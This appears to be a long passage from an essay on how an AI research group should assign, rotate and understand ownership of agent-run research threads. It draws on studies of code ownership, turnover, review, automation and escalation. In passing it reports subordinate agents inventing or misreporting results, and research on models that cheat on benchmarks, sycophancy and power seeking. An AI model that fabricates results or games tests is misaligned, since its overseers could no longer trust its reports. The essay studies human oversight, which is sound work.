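Changing who owns the work and seeing what happens would be more informative. *Ownership in the Hands of Accountability at Brightsquid* (Koana, Chew and colleagues, 2023) describes how Brightsquid did something like this in March 2020. Product managers had previously broken each customer need into tasks for developers. Under the new system, one developer received the whole need, designed a solution, defined the tasks, brought in colleagues and reported on progress. This developer was much like a thread's owner, who also answers for a question and leaves many of the steps to others.

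In the four projects that Koana and colleagues examined, developers fixed 1,248 bugs in the two years before the change and 267 in the two years after. But they also made fewer changes to the code, 2,146 before and 680 after. Bug fixes per 100 code changes fell from 58 to 39. The new system may have contributed to this drop, but the pandemic began in the same month as the change, the projects were two years older, and no comparable projects kept the old system.

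None of these measures accounts for the order in which people worked, which is their most important weakness for rotation. Suppose the cheating thread has four owners in a year, one after another, and each makes 25 of the 100 decisions about it. Ownership for the year is 0.25 and all four count as major contributors, just as if they had run the thread together all year, even though only one person was in charge at any given time.

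Bird and colleagues found that failures in Windows were associated with minor contributors. Their results are therefore a reason to worry about a colleague who steps into an unfamiliar thread while its owner is away, gives the agents one instruction and leaves, but they are not evidence against planned rotation. Bird and colleagues advise speaking first to someone who knows the work, which would be easy for the six researchers to do.

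### How many people a project can lose

A dominant owner creates the opposite danger, that nobody else understands the work. Programmers measure this danger with the truck factor, the smallest number of people whose departure would leave a project without enough knowledge to continue. The name comes from asking how many developers a truck would have to hit to stall the project.

Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, estimate this number from the record of changes. They give each developer a score for each file, using weights from earlier research:

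score = 3.293 + 1.098 × F + 0.164 × D − 0.321 × ln(1 + A)

F is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, D is the number of changes the developer made to it, and A is the number other people made. Creating or changing the file raises the developer's score, and other people's changes lower it, though each one lowers it by less than the last. A developer counts as an author of the file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score for that file.

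If the creator of a file has made ten changes and a colleague has made five, the creator scores 5.46 and the colleague 3.34. The colleague's score is only 61% of the creator's, so the file has one author. Avelino and colleagues then remove developers one at a time, always choosing the remaining developer who is an author of the most files, until more than half of the files have no author left. The truck factor is the number of developers removed.

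Avelino and colleagues applied the method to 133 of the most popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The truck factor was one or two in 65% of the projects. An earlier version of the work, *What is the Truck Factor of popular GitHub applications?*, reported the same result for 74% of the 133 applications, so the exact figure depends on details of the analysis. The researchers also surveyed developers of 67 systems. In 84% of the valid answers, developers at least partly agreed that the method had identified the main authors, but only 53% were at least partly positive about the truck factor estimate.

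The truck factor can also make a group look safer than it is. Suppose each of the group's six researchers owns two of the twelve threads, and only the owner understands each thread. Three departures would leave exactly half the threads with nobody who knows them, and the threshold is more than half, so the truck factor is four. But a single resignation would still leave two threads that nobody understands. A list of the threads that only one person knows would be more useful to the group.

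### What leaves with people

Giving each thread a deputy might make it much less likely that a thread loses everyone who knows it. Suppose each researcher has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year. If only the owner knows each of the 12 threads, an average of 12 × 0.1 = 1.2 threads a year will lose their only informed person. If a deputy also knows each thread, and the two leave independently, an average of 12 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.12 threads will lose both people in the same year, or about one thread every eight years.

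People who work closely together may not leave independently. If an owner who leaves to found a company takes the deputy along half the time, an average of 0.6 threads a year lose both people, five times as many as if their departures were independent.

The choice of deputies also matters. If the six researchers form three pairs and each partner is the other's deputy, the group can lose four threads when two people resign. If no two threads depend on the same two people, it can lose at most one. When departures are independent, the average loss is 0.12 threads a year under both arrangements, but the group with fixed pairs loses threads in fewer years and loses far more when it does.

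A software project can lose far more knowledge to turnover in a bad quarter than in an average one. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss*, Rigby and colleagues (2016) applied methods that banks use to estimate extreme losses to Chrome and to a project at Avaya, a telecommunications company. They treated a file as abandoned once people who had left the project were responsible for at least 90% of its lines. Avaya's project lost an average of 209 files a quarter, and they estimated that it would lose at least 642 in the worst 5% of quarters.

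The second number is less certain than it looks, because Rigby and colleagues had only eight quarters of data for Avaya and extrapolated the rest of the curve. When Nassif and Robillard repeated the analysis in *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects* (2017), their threshold for a bad quarter at Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, was 682 files, compared with the 444 that Rigby's team had found using a different period. But they saw the same general pattern of mostly small losses and occasional very large ones in almost all of the eight projects they studied. They also found that abandoned files often stayed in use for a long time without anyone taking them over.

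Counting lines can exaggerate the loss because it treats a colleague who has read a file many times without editing it as knowing nothing about it. Simulations that remove people at random can exaggerate it too. In both projects that Rigby and colleagues studied, developers who had contributed more seemed less likely to leave, so a flat 10% departure rate may be too pessimistic for the most involved owners.

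Most developers who took over abandoned files were experienced. Wilson (2021), in a review with the same title as the paper, quotes the finding that 81% of them at Avaya had been there for at least a year. At Chrome the figure was 54%, and newcomers in their first quarter took over only 16% of the files. Hiring a replacement therefore doesn't immediately replace what a departing owner knew, and the work is likely to fall on colleagues who already have their own threads.

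Rigby and colleagues also tried to identify a suitable successor for each file from records of who had worked on related files. They picked the right person between 34% and 48% of the time, and estimated that having successors would reduce the expected loss by up to 15%. In the calculation above, deputies reduce the average loss by 90%. The two figures measure different things, but the gap shows how much the calculation depends on deputies knowing the thread itself, not just similar work. If half of the group's deputies have stopped following their threads, the average loss rises from 0.12 to 0.66 threads a year.

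### Spreading knowledge through reviews

Teams can spread knowledge without moving ownership by choosing who reviews each code change. In most companies, a colleague reads each change before it goes in. The obvious choice is the person who knows the file best, but then only that expert learns more about it.

In *Mitigating Turnover with Code Review Recommendation* (2020), Mirsaeedi and Rigby tested other ways of choosing reviewers on the recorded histories of software projects. Choosing reviewers only to spread knowledge and keep it in the project reduced the number of files at risk from departures by 29%, but it also reduced the reviewers' expertise by 26%, which they considered unacceptable. They therefore developed a mixed rule that picks an expert when enough people know the files, and a reviewer less familiar with them when too few do. This rule reduced the files at risk by 28% and slightly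 increased expertise.

*Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* (Hajari, Malmir and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version that also accounts for each reviewer's workload. This version gives the review to an expert with few open reviews, unless only one developer knows one of the files, in which case it gives the review to someone else. In the paper's tests, expertise rose by 3%, the concentration of work on a few reviewers fell by 12%, and the number of files at risk fell by 28%.

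These gains are estimates of what would have happened if people had followed the recommendations, and they assume that someone who reviews a file then knows it. In a 2023 experiment with 28,000 authors of code changes, Meta tried a system that favoured less busy reviewers. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* reports that programmers accepted a less busy reviewer who had reasonable expertise, but often ignored the system's top suggestion. Finishing their change that day was presumably more on their minds than the chance that a colleague might resign the next year.

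The six researchers could use the mixed rule with little change. Each month, a colleague checks the latest results of every thread. If the owner and the deputy both know the thread well, the check goes to whichever other researcher knows the subject best and has time. If only the owner knows it well, the check goes to the deputy or to someone who could become one. This second kind of check will probably be less expert, so it would be unwise to use it in a month when the group has to decide whether to publish.

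### Moving people on purpose

Job rotation is a more drastic way to spread knowledge. In a study published in 2010, Tor Erlend Fægri, Tore Dybå and Torgeir Dingsøyr worked with a software company that had its developers take turns in customer support so that their knowledge would overlap more. This was action research, in which researchers help introduce the change they are studying, so it can't show how the company would have fared without rotation. It does illustrate the trade-off: a developer who answers customers' questions may learn about parts of the product that only a colleague knew, but isn't writing code in the meantime.

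In 2017, Santos and colleagues reviewed the evidence on moving software engineers between projects. The benefits included a wider exchange of knowledge and less monotony, while the drawbacks included extra mental effort and lower productivity as engineers settled in. Most of this evidence comes from engineers' and managers' reports about their work, so it is better evidence of how people experience rotation than of whether the software had fewer defects.

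Some of the benefits will be smaller for a research group. Rotation relieves boredom for someone who has spent three years on the same payroll program, but a research thread may last only a few months and change direction several times.

How much a change of owner slows the work also depends on the work's condition. Borg and colleagues found that developers who had made less than 10% of a file's changes needed 45% more time for small changes when the code was of poor quality, and 93% more for large ones. All three researchers work for CodeScene, which sells the tool they used to rate the code, so an independent check would be welcome. If the result holds, the owner of a messy thread should tidy it before passing it on, because the mess would further slow a new owner who is still learning the work.

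Microsoft's Office division encourages its engineers to move around within the organisation, and Greiler and colleagues say that this leads to a kind of collective ownership. A laboratory that rotates its owners could end up with the same arrangement unintentionally. After a year, four people might have owned the cheating thread, and all four might feel free to instruct its agents. To avoid this, the group could let former owners advise but allow only the current owner to change what the agents do.

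### When agents write the code

None of the measures above works if agents make nearly all the changes. In the project by Chen and colleagues, agents wrote the code for every method they tried. If the version control system records those changes under the agents' names, even the most attentive human owner isn't a contributor by Bird's definition. If it records them under the name of the person who started the agents, that person has an ownership of 1.0 even if they haven't read any of the code. Counting lines instead of changes doesn't help, because the agents wrote the lines too.

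The truck factor has the same defect. Counting agents as authors would make a project look safe because agents don't resign. But the agents in that project began each attempt in a fresh session. Under Rigby and colleagues' definition, an agent could count as having left the project when its session ended, and everything it wrote would then count as abandoned. Both results are absurd because the measure should depend on whether someone still on the project can understand the work.

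Approval records don't reliably show who understands a thread, because someone who signs off twenty threads without reading them would appear to know all twenty. The group needs to ask people instead. A colleague could ask the owner and the deputy separately why the agents are using the current benchmark and which result they trust least. If only the owner can answer, the thread has just one informed person.

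Some of what software teams lose through turnover may matter less with agents. Rigby and colleagues point out that departing developers take knowledge of their decisions with them. Agents can record many of their decisions as they work, as Chen's agents did in their short papers. A new owner can read these even if every earlier owner has left, although there may be far too many to read.

The owner's reasons are easier to lose. Suppose the owner of the cheating thread rejected a benchmark in March because its questions seemed too easy, and told nobody why. The agents' files show only that they stopped using it. In June, a new owner who needs another test finds the old benchmark, finds no recorded objection to it and starts using it again.

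## How much an owner must understand, and how many threads one person can hold

The owner who revived the rejected benchmark in June could have read every file the agents wrote and still made the same mistake. Judging a thread takes more than knowing what has happened in it. Judging also takes hours, so the more an owner must understand about each thread, the fewer threads one person can hold.

### Beyond the summary

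An owner should be able to state the thread's main assumption, name a result that would overturn its conclusion, and recognise a finding that is too good or too strange to believe. On the cheating thread, the main assumption is that a model with a better benchmark score also cheats less elsewhere. A model that improved on the benchmark but cheated as much as before on unfamiliar tasks would overturn the conclusion. If cheating fell from 40% to zero after ten minutes of training, the owner should suspect the evaluator before believing the result.

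Somebody with a shallow understanding might correctly report, from a summary, that the new training method cuts cheating by 30 points on three benchmarks with little loss of ability. But they can't say which benchmark provides the best evidence, or whether 30 points is more than similar methods usually achieve, because the summary didn't include either. A useful test of understanding therefore includes questions that can't be answered from the summary.

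*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a formal version of such a test. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research, study it, and spend perhaps 90 minutes questioning the people responsible for it, much as examiners do at a thesis defence. The researchers could use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or compose answers. Auditors could depart from their agenda to expose rehearsed answers, and would look for evidence that the researchers understood the work when they approved it. If the researchers failed, the work and any release that depends on it would stop until somebody understood the work.

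Bodkin and colleagues require a thorough understanding of a project's design, code and process, but only "good familiarity" with its findings. The owner of a research thread should probably reverse these priorities. An agent can explain how the code loads its data when needed, but the owner has to decide whether the results support the conclusion. The owner should still know in detail any code that could produce a false result, such as the evaluator on the cheating thread.

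The proposal also lets a team pass if its members can answer all the questions between them, since one person rarely can. An owner could likewise leave some details of the code to the deputy. But an owner who needs the deputy to explain the thread's assumptions should probably hand ownership to the deputy.

Large laboratories would have to sample their work. According to Bodkin and colleagues, if researchers fail to understand a quarter of it, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one piece they don't understand. The group of six can test all twelve threads each month, which takes three hours at fifteen minutes per thread.

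### What detailed knowledge catches

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data encounters an unfamiliar kind of data. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional computing power to answer each question and write a paper. Researchers who had written the original papers, and so knew the questions intimately, then graded the results as if for the conference.

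They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. In the project on tables, the agents tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The review also traced most of what remained to earlier researchers' work. The review of the personas paper objected that the agents seemed to have hand-picked their five main traits, and that one of their measures might be circular.

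The agents' own AI reviewer had raised many of the same objections, including the one about hand-picked traits. But it listed the fatal objections among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight, adding caveats when they should have redesigned the experiments. The human experts therefore mainly contributed a sense of which objections mattered most. Because both papers were poor, the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewer would have recognised a good one.

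The experts also saw the work too late to fix it. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The agent studying tables had rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours and did not change course in the remaining 110. An owner who read these threads once a week would have found a finished paper with a weak result. By checking on the first evening, the owner could have asked for larger tests while there was time to run them.

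Knowing what would overturn a conclusion helps an owner decide which test to ask for. Late in the personas project, the agent compared its method with a rival one under the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. An owner who knew the claim depended on this comparison would have asked for it first.

Agents can do some of the checking without the owner. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which subordinate agents invented or misreported results, and the coordinating agent caught all five. An owner who repeats such checks has less time to decide whether the experiment was worth running.

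Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their reviewers knew AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach to the question. They also acknowledge that the study covered only two papers, and that members of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. A second run on the question about tables, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, produced similar failures.

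The reviewers knew what to look for because they had spent months on the question themselves. A thread's owner may never get that experience, since the agents run the experiments from the first day.

### How supervision erodes understanding

Psychologists noticed this problem in factories and cockpits long before language models. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that operators of an automated plant must still monitor it, and take over or call for help when it fails. They need practised skills to take over and knowledge of the process to diagnose the fault, but they exercise neither when they only watch. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first automated plants had operators who had learned to run them by hand, an advantage later plants would not have.

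Most of today's senior researchers are like those first operators. They can tell that a result looks odd because they once spent weeks producing similar results. A researcher who joins the group now might own two threads without ever having run such an experiment. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of three fields, concludes that technology has become faster and more reliable but the problems Bainbridge described remain.

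Losing manual skill matters less in research than losing the ability to diagnose problems, because a thread's owner can usually stop the agents and read for an afternoon, while a plant operator may have only seconds to take control. In a 1995 experiment, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris found that people who had left navigation decisions to a fully automatic aid took longer to decide for themselves when it failed. They had perceived the information in front of them well enough but understood less of what it meant. An owner who knows every score on a thread but can't explain any of them is in a similar position.

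Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who writes that his fellow researchers are becoming both less able and less willing to take "true ownership" of work that models drive. He adds that he barely looks at raw code anymore. This is one person's impression, but he is well placed to observe the work.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes two shortcuts that make this kind of work manageable. Experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Both save time and often work, but they would be reckless on the cheating thread, because that thread is about models that pass tests without doing the work.

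The best measurements of what happens to human attention as AI produces more work come from a software company that set out to double its output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) there from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The number of pull requests had roughly tripled since early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them had grown by half.

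The share of changes that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with at least one written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month both before and after, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for careful reading, and approved the rest without comment as the number of changes grew.

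He and colleagues found no visible drop in quality. The share of changes that undid earlier ones declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the lost reading was unnecessary. However, these measures only capture faults that somebody notices soon afterwards, and they don't show whether anyone at the company could still explain the code. Errors in research are even less likely to be caught this way, since a false conclusion on the cheating thread could become the starting point for another thread.

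*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that people can lose their grasp of a system in this way long before a failure reveals it. The group's monthly questions would expose the loss sooner than counting errors would.

### How many threads fit in a day

Robotics researchers have a simple formula for how many machines one person can supervise. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), call this number the fan-out. It depends on how long a robot remains effective after its user turns away, and how much attention it needs at each visit. For research threads, the formula becomes:

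fan-out = (time a thread can run unattended ÷ attention time per visit) + 1

The formula adds one to include the thread the person is currently visiting. If each thread can run for six hours and a visit takes 45 minutes, one person can handle 6 ÷ 0.75 + 1 = 9 threads. If a visit takes two hours, the number is 6 ÷ 2 + 1 = 4.

The two visits may differ mostly in how much the owner understands. An owner can read the latest scores and approve the agents' next step in 45 minutes. Checking those scores against the choice of benchmark three weeks ago, and thinking about what else could explain them, might take two hours. A laboratory could more than double the number of threads per person by expecting its owners to understand less, and this would be an improvement according to the formula.

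It is also easy to overestimate how long a thread can run unattended. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot may approach its target at full speed while heading into a dead end, and they found that users often noticed this before the robot did. In the project on personas, the agent kept working for six days, but it had settled on a poor direction after five hours and, by that standard, needed a visit then.

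Visits also get longer as the number of threads rises. Olsen and Goodrich divide a visit into choosing which robot to attend to, recovering its context, planning what it should do, and turning the plan into an instruction. With more robots, choosing one and recovering its context both take more effort. They expected recovering context to limit fan-out the most, however capable the robots became.

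Suppose each visit takes 45 minutes plus five minutes for every thread the owner holds, because holding more threads makes each one harder to recall. Suppose also that each thread's next visit must start within 7.5 hours of the start of its last one. With nine threads, a visit takes 90 minutes and visiting them all takes 13.5 hours, which is too long. The owner can hold at most six threads, since six visits of 75 minutes take exactly 7.5 hours.

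Waiting further lowers the number of threads one owner can hold. If all nine threads stop overnight and the owner gives each one 45 minutes in the morning, the last thread waits six hours. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell studied such delays in 2008 with simulated drones. They counted the time each drone lost while the operator reoriented, while it queued for attention, and while the operator failed to notice that it needed attention. Including these delays cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%. A cut that large would reduce nine threads to three. The operator's failure to notice was the largest cause.

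Waiting for a person's attention does less harm in research than with aircraft. A drone may run out of fuel while it waits, but a paused research thread mostly wastes reserved computing time. An owner's failure to notice a problem matters at least as much in research, because agents that have made a mistake don't pause. Making agents wait for the owner before decisions that are hard to undo, such as replacing a benchmark, would help, even though it would lengthen the queue.

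The formula has two further weaknesses. It assumes the owner does nothing else. If meetings and other work take up half the day, nine threads become four and four become two. Studies of this kind, including Crandall and Cummings (2007), also tend to assume that each robot's task is independent of the others. Two threads that share a benchmark are quicker to visit one after the other, but a flaw in the benchmark means both need attention at once.

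### Measurements with AI agents

The few measurements from 2026 suggest most people supervise about three agents at a time. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran several coding agents in parallel. Eight of them typically ran three. The most any of them had run in the usual way was eight, although one handed small, isolated jobs to as many as 20 cloud agents.

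Long and colleagues then built a dashboard that planned the agents' work, summarised it, and flagged agents that needed help. Sixteen developers worked on short sets of coding tasks with and without it. With the dashboard, the average peak number of agents rose from 2.31 to 3.25, and developers completed 63% more tasks per minute. But they did not feel significantly more in control, or more successful at redirecting agents. An owner could easily mistake keeping more agents busy for being able to judge more threads.

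These tasks lasted about 15 minutes. The formula depends only on the ratio of running time to attention, so in principle the same limit could apply to threads that run for hours. But an owner who returns after two days may remember less of the task than a developer who returns after two minutes. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of 17 developers, also looked at fairly small tasks and leaves longer ones to future research.

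Long unattended runs may also be less common than announcements about automated research suggest. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI agent systems in use, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. It also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. People had to review about 39% of one system's work and about 30% of the other's to reach the same reliability. A laboratory therefore can't use accuracy alone to work out how much attention its agents need.

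Agents can take over some of the watching. One developer in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) had other agents detect when an agent was stuck and help it recover, and another had models from different companies check each other's work. This spares the owner visits that don't require judgment. It is harder to spare the owner the work of correcting agents, and some developers found repeatedly telling an agent the same thing more tiring than writing the code themselves. An owner who occasionally does a piece of work by hand avoids that repetition and also keeps some of the practice that Bainbridge worried people would lose.

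Nobody seems to have measured how many threads lasting weeks or months one researcher can understand at once. If each visit to a thread takes two hours and a researcher has half a day for visits, there is time for two threads, which is how many each of the six researchers already has. A researcher could take on a third if they knew its subject well. With nine, they would almost certainly be approving work they hadn't read.

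### Switching between threads, and learning a new one

A busy owner can seem slow because of time spent switching between threads or time spent learning a new one. An owner with four threads loses time to switching every day, even if nobody ever rotates, while a new owner with a single thread doesn't have to switch but still has to learn it.

Sophie Leroy's experiments, published in 2009, partly explain why people do worse after switching tasks. People who moved to a new task before finishing the previous one kept thinking about the unfinished one, and performed worse on the new task. Leroy called this attention residue. It could persist even when people had finished the earlier task, but those who had finished under time pressure found it easier to let go. Owners almost never finish a research thread before turning to the next one, so some residue is likely after each switch.

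Programmers also need time to find their place again. In a study from around 2010, Chris Parnin and Spencer Rugaber analysed about 10,000 recorded sessions from 86 programmers. The programmers resumed editing within a minute of returning to the work in only about a tenth of the sessions. Most first looked through several parts of the code. One developer interviewed by Long and colleagues had the same trouble with agents. After concentrating on one window, they couldn't remember or even find the instructions given in another.

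A few minutes of writing at the end of a visit can reduce both problems. In 2018, Leroy and Theresa Glomb reported that people who noted where they had stopped and what they would do when they returned carried less attention residue into the interrupting task. The owner of the cheating thread might write, "Waiting for the scores on unfamiliar tasks. If they haven't improved, stop the current method." The second sentence also records what would overturn the conclusion.

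Fewer, longer visits also reduce switching. If recovering a thread's context takes 15 minutes, an owner who visits each of two threads three times a day spends an hour and a half a day on recovery. Visiting each once a day cuts that to half an hour, but lets a wrong turn go unnoticed for longer. Early in a thread, when the agents are choosing a direction, the extra hour is probably worth it.

Ramping up takes far longer than switching. In a 2010 study of software projects, Minghui Zhou and Audris Mockus counted the tasks that developers completed each month after joining. The number levelled off within a few months in three small and medium-sized projects, and after up to a year in a large one. Because the tasks also became harder, Zhou and Mockus adjusted for difficulty and found that productivity was still rising at the end of the three years they measured.

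A research thread is much smaller than most software projects, and a new owner from the same group already knows the field, so they should need weeks at most to learn the thread. However, Zhou and Mockus measured people's output, and learning to judge work done by other people or agents may take a different amount of time. Their adjusted figures also suggest that people keep learning well after their output looks normal.

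When agents do the work, people can no longer judge from output how much a newcomer has learned. A new programmer who doesn't know the code completes few tasks, and everyone can see it. But when the cheating thread gets a new owner, the agents keep producing results at the same rate even if the owner understands nothing.

### Learning with an AI assistant

A new owner can ask an agent to explain the thread, which should help them learn it faster. At the company studied by He and colleagues, the 42 managers increased their output by about 86% after they started using AI, more than any other group, though the sample is small. AI presumably let managers who had written little code for some time contribute again. In older parts of the codebase, however, developers of all kinds gained only about 12%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. This could mean that AI is a poor substitute for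 knowing a system's history, but the older code also used older technology, which could explain the smaller gain.

People can contribute to a project without understanding it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 developers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with a programming library they didn't know, and randomly assigned some of them an AI assistant. Those with the assistant were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz about the library afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it. Developers who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who had it write the code. But the developers chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been more interested in learning.

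A thread's new owner is like the developers who asked for explanations, since the agents already write the code. But explanations can create false confidence. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite research in which users took fluent writing or citations as a sign that an AI's answer was accurate. An owner who reads an agent's clear account of why it changed the benchmark could feel well informed about a change that made no sense.

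The written record may be unclear. Kirgis and colleagues asked their agents to rewrite both papers to be more accessible, but the reviewers still struggled with them. Nguyen found it "impossible to quickly distill what is noise and what is important". He knew the subject as well as anyone, so a new owner who knows less would probably do worse.

A group that rotates its owners should not rely on reviewers to compensate by checking a new owner's AI-assisted work more carefully. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that changes people made with AI passed faster and with less scrutiny when the contributor had little ownership of the code than when the contributor was a core member. About two thirds of these AI-assisted changes came from contributors with no ownership at all. The changes from contributors with little ownership may, however, have been easier.

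Bodkin and colleagues suggest allowing two months to re-establish understanding of an important system after an expert leaves. They propose this as a deadline rather than report it as a measurement, and some research threads would end sooner. The group could instead measure its own ramp-up times. Before each new result on the cheating thread comes in, the new and previous owners would separately write down what they expect and what would surprise them, without asking an agent. Ramp-up is over when the new owner's predictions are about as good as the previous owner's, even if the new owner feels informed before then.

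## Whether a new owner notices what the previous one missed

A new owner who predicts a thread's results as well as the previous owner did may also share the previous owner's mistaken beliefs. Rotation improves the research only if changing owners exposes errors. A newcomer may see an option that the previous owner was too familiar with the thread to notice, or may drop a bad decision more easily because somebody else made it. The previous owner may also admit problems sooner, knowing that a colleague will soon review the files.

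### When a familiar solution hides a better one

*Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) describes a 1942 experiment in which the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out water with three jars. In one problem, the jars held 21, 127 and 3 units and the target was 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off 21 units once and 3 units twice. Several more problems could be solved the same way. Luchins then gave people jars of 23, 49 and 3 units with a target of 20. The practised method still works, but 23 − 3 is much quicker, and most people missed it. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25, the practised method fails. Many people declared this problem insoluble, although the answer is 28 − 3. People who had not seen the earlier problems solved it quickly.

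People who have learned one way to solve a problem often keep using it and miss a better one. Psychologists call this fixation, or the Einstellung effect. It is the best argument for handing a thread to a newcomer, because in experiments on the effect, people with less experience of the task did better.

Even experts can miss a better solution after spotting a familiar one. Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet showed strong chess players a position with two ways to win and asked for the faster one. One was a smothered mate, a five-move pattern every good player knows, and the other took three moves but was less familiar. Players who had spotted the smothered mate seemed unable to see the shorter win. They found it in a nearly identical position where a bishop stood on a different square and ruled out the familiar pattern, according to Scientific American's *How Psychologists Study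 the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (2014).

An owner can't escape fixation simply by deciding to keep an open mind. In *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010) tracked chess players' eyes and found that their attention stayed on whatever fitted their first idea, even when they believed they were looking for alternatives. In *Inflexibility of Experts*, the same researchers estimate that the familiar solution reduced experts to the level of players about three standard deviations weaker, though the very best players were less affected.

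Luchins's volunteers became fixated by the problems they had just solved, so a fresh person did better. The chess players' fixation came from something every strong player knows, so replacing one master with another would not have helped. Similarly, if the owner of the cheating thread keeps approving variations on one training method because the last five worked, a colleague who never saw those results may look elsewhere. But if all six researchers learned to measure cheating in the same way, any of them would probably make the same mistake.

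Moving the bishop helped without a change of player, and a group can do something similar by ruling out the familiar method for a while. Chen and colleagues tried this with two additional agents, which could use a method only if an AI judge rated it sufficiently novel. One worked on sycophancy, where a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief, and the other on power seeking. The novelty score of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The novel methods did at least as well as the usual ones on the benchmarks the agents were optimising, but in open-ended audits the novel method was much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. A new approach is therefore worth testing, though it can easily be worse than the old one.

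### Defending one's own decisions

People also stick with a bad decision because they made it. In an experiment published in 1976, Barry Staw asked business students to act as a company executive dividing research money between two divisions. Some students chose which division to back, while others were told that a previous executive had chosen. When the chosen division did badly, students who had picked it gave it about $13 million of a further $20 million, while those who had inherited the choice gave it less than $10 million. This is close to a test of rotation, since the second group had taken over someone else's project.

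Staw called the pattern escalation of commitment. Persisting isn't always foolish, though. *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action* (Staw, 1981) notes that further investment can often recover an earlier loss. The week-long GLM run is a good example.

*Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) is a field study that followed 132 Californian banks for nine years. After senior managers left, the banks set aside more money for bad loans and wrote more of them off. The new managers seem to have recognised losses that their predecessors were reluctant to accept.

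But banks may replace managers because loans are going bad, in which case the losses would have appeared under any manager. *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* avoids this problem by studying Indian banks whose chief executives left because they had reached retirement age. Their successors still set aside more for future losses and also reduced lending. Share prices fell afterwards, either because investors learned of hidden losses or because they expected less business.

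Even when the previous chief executive retired, another possible explanation for losses announced early is that the new one benefits from announcing them then, because people will blame the predecessor and later results will look better by comparison. A thread's new owner has a similar incentive to throw out the previous owner's results, because doing so looks rigorous and few people will check whether the results were sound.

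A group that wants to know whether rotation helps should count false alarms as well as errors found. Suppose new owners reject six earlier results, of which three were wrong, while owners who stayed reject three, of which two were wrong. The new owners caught one more error, but they discarded three sound results instead of one. Whether that is better overall depends on how much harm a false result would do compared with the work of repeating a few experiments.

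Escalation may also be weaker when agents do the work. Staw's students defended a choice they had made personally, whereas the owner of an AI-run thread may only have approved a method that an agent proposed. That owner has less to defend, so a successor has less of an advantage. The choice of benchmark is an exception if the owner made it personally, as the researchers did in Chen's project.

### Expecting a successor

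A rotation rule can improve the work before a new owner arrives. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010), in *Information and incentives inside the firm*, studied a commercial bank that routinely reassigned its loan officers to different borrowers. The officers regularly reported how likely each borrower was to repay. When an officer expected to lose a borrower to a colleague, the reports became more accurate and contained more bad news. The bank's lending decisions then depended more on the reports.

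The officers had apparently known some of the bad news and withheld it because it reflected badly on their judgment. In a 2008 draft of the study, Hertzberg and colleagues explain the change by arguing that reporting bad news about one's own loan hurts an officer's career less than having a successor expose it.

In an example with invented numbers, the owner of the cheating thread knows that the evaluator sometimes misses a disguised form of cheating. The owner would lose two points of reputation by admitting this and ten if somebody else revealed it, so staying silent is better for the owner as long as the chance of exposure is below 20%. That chance may be 5% if the owner expects to keep the thread. If a colleague will take over next month and read the code, it may be 40%, and the owner does better to admit the problem now.

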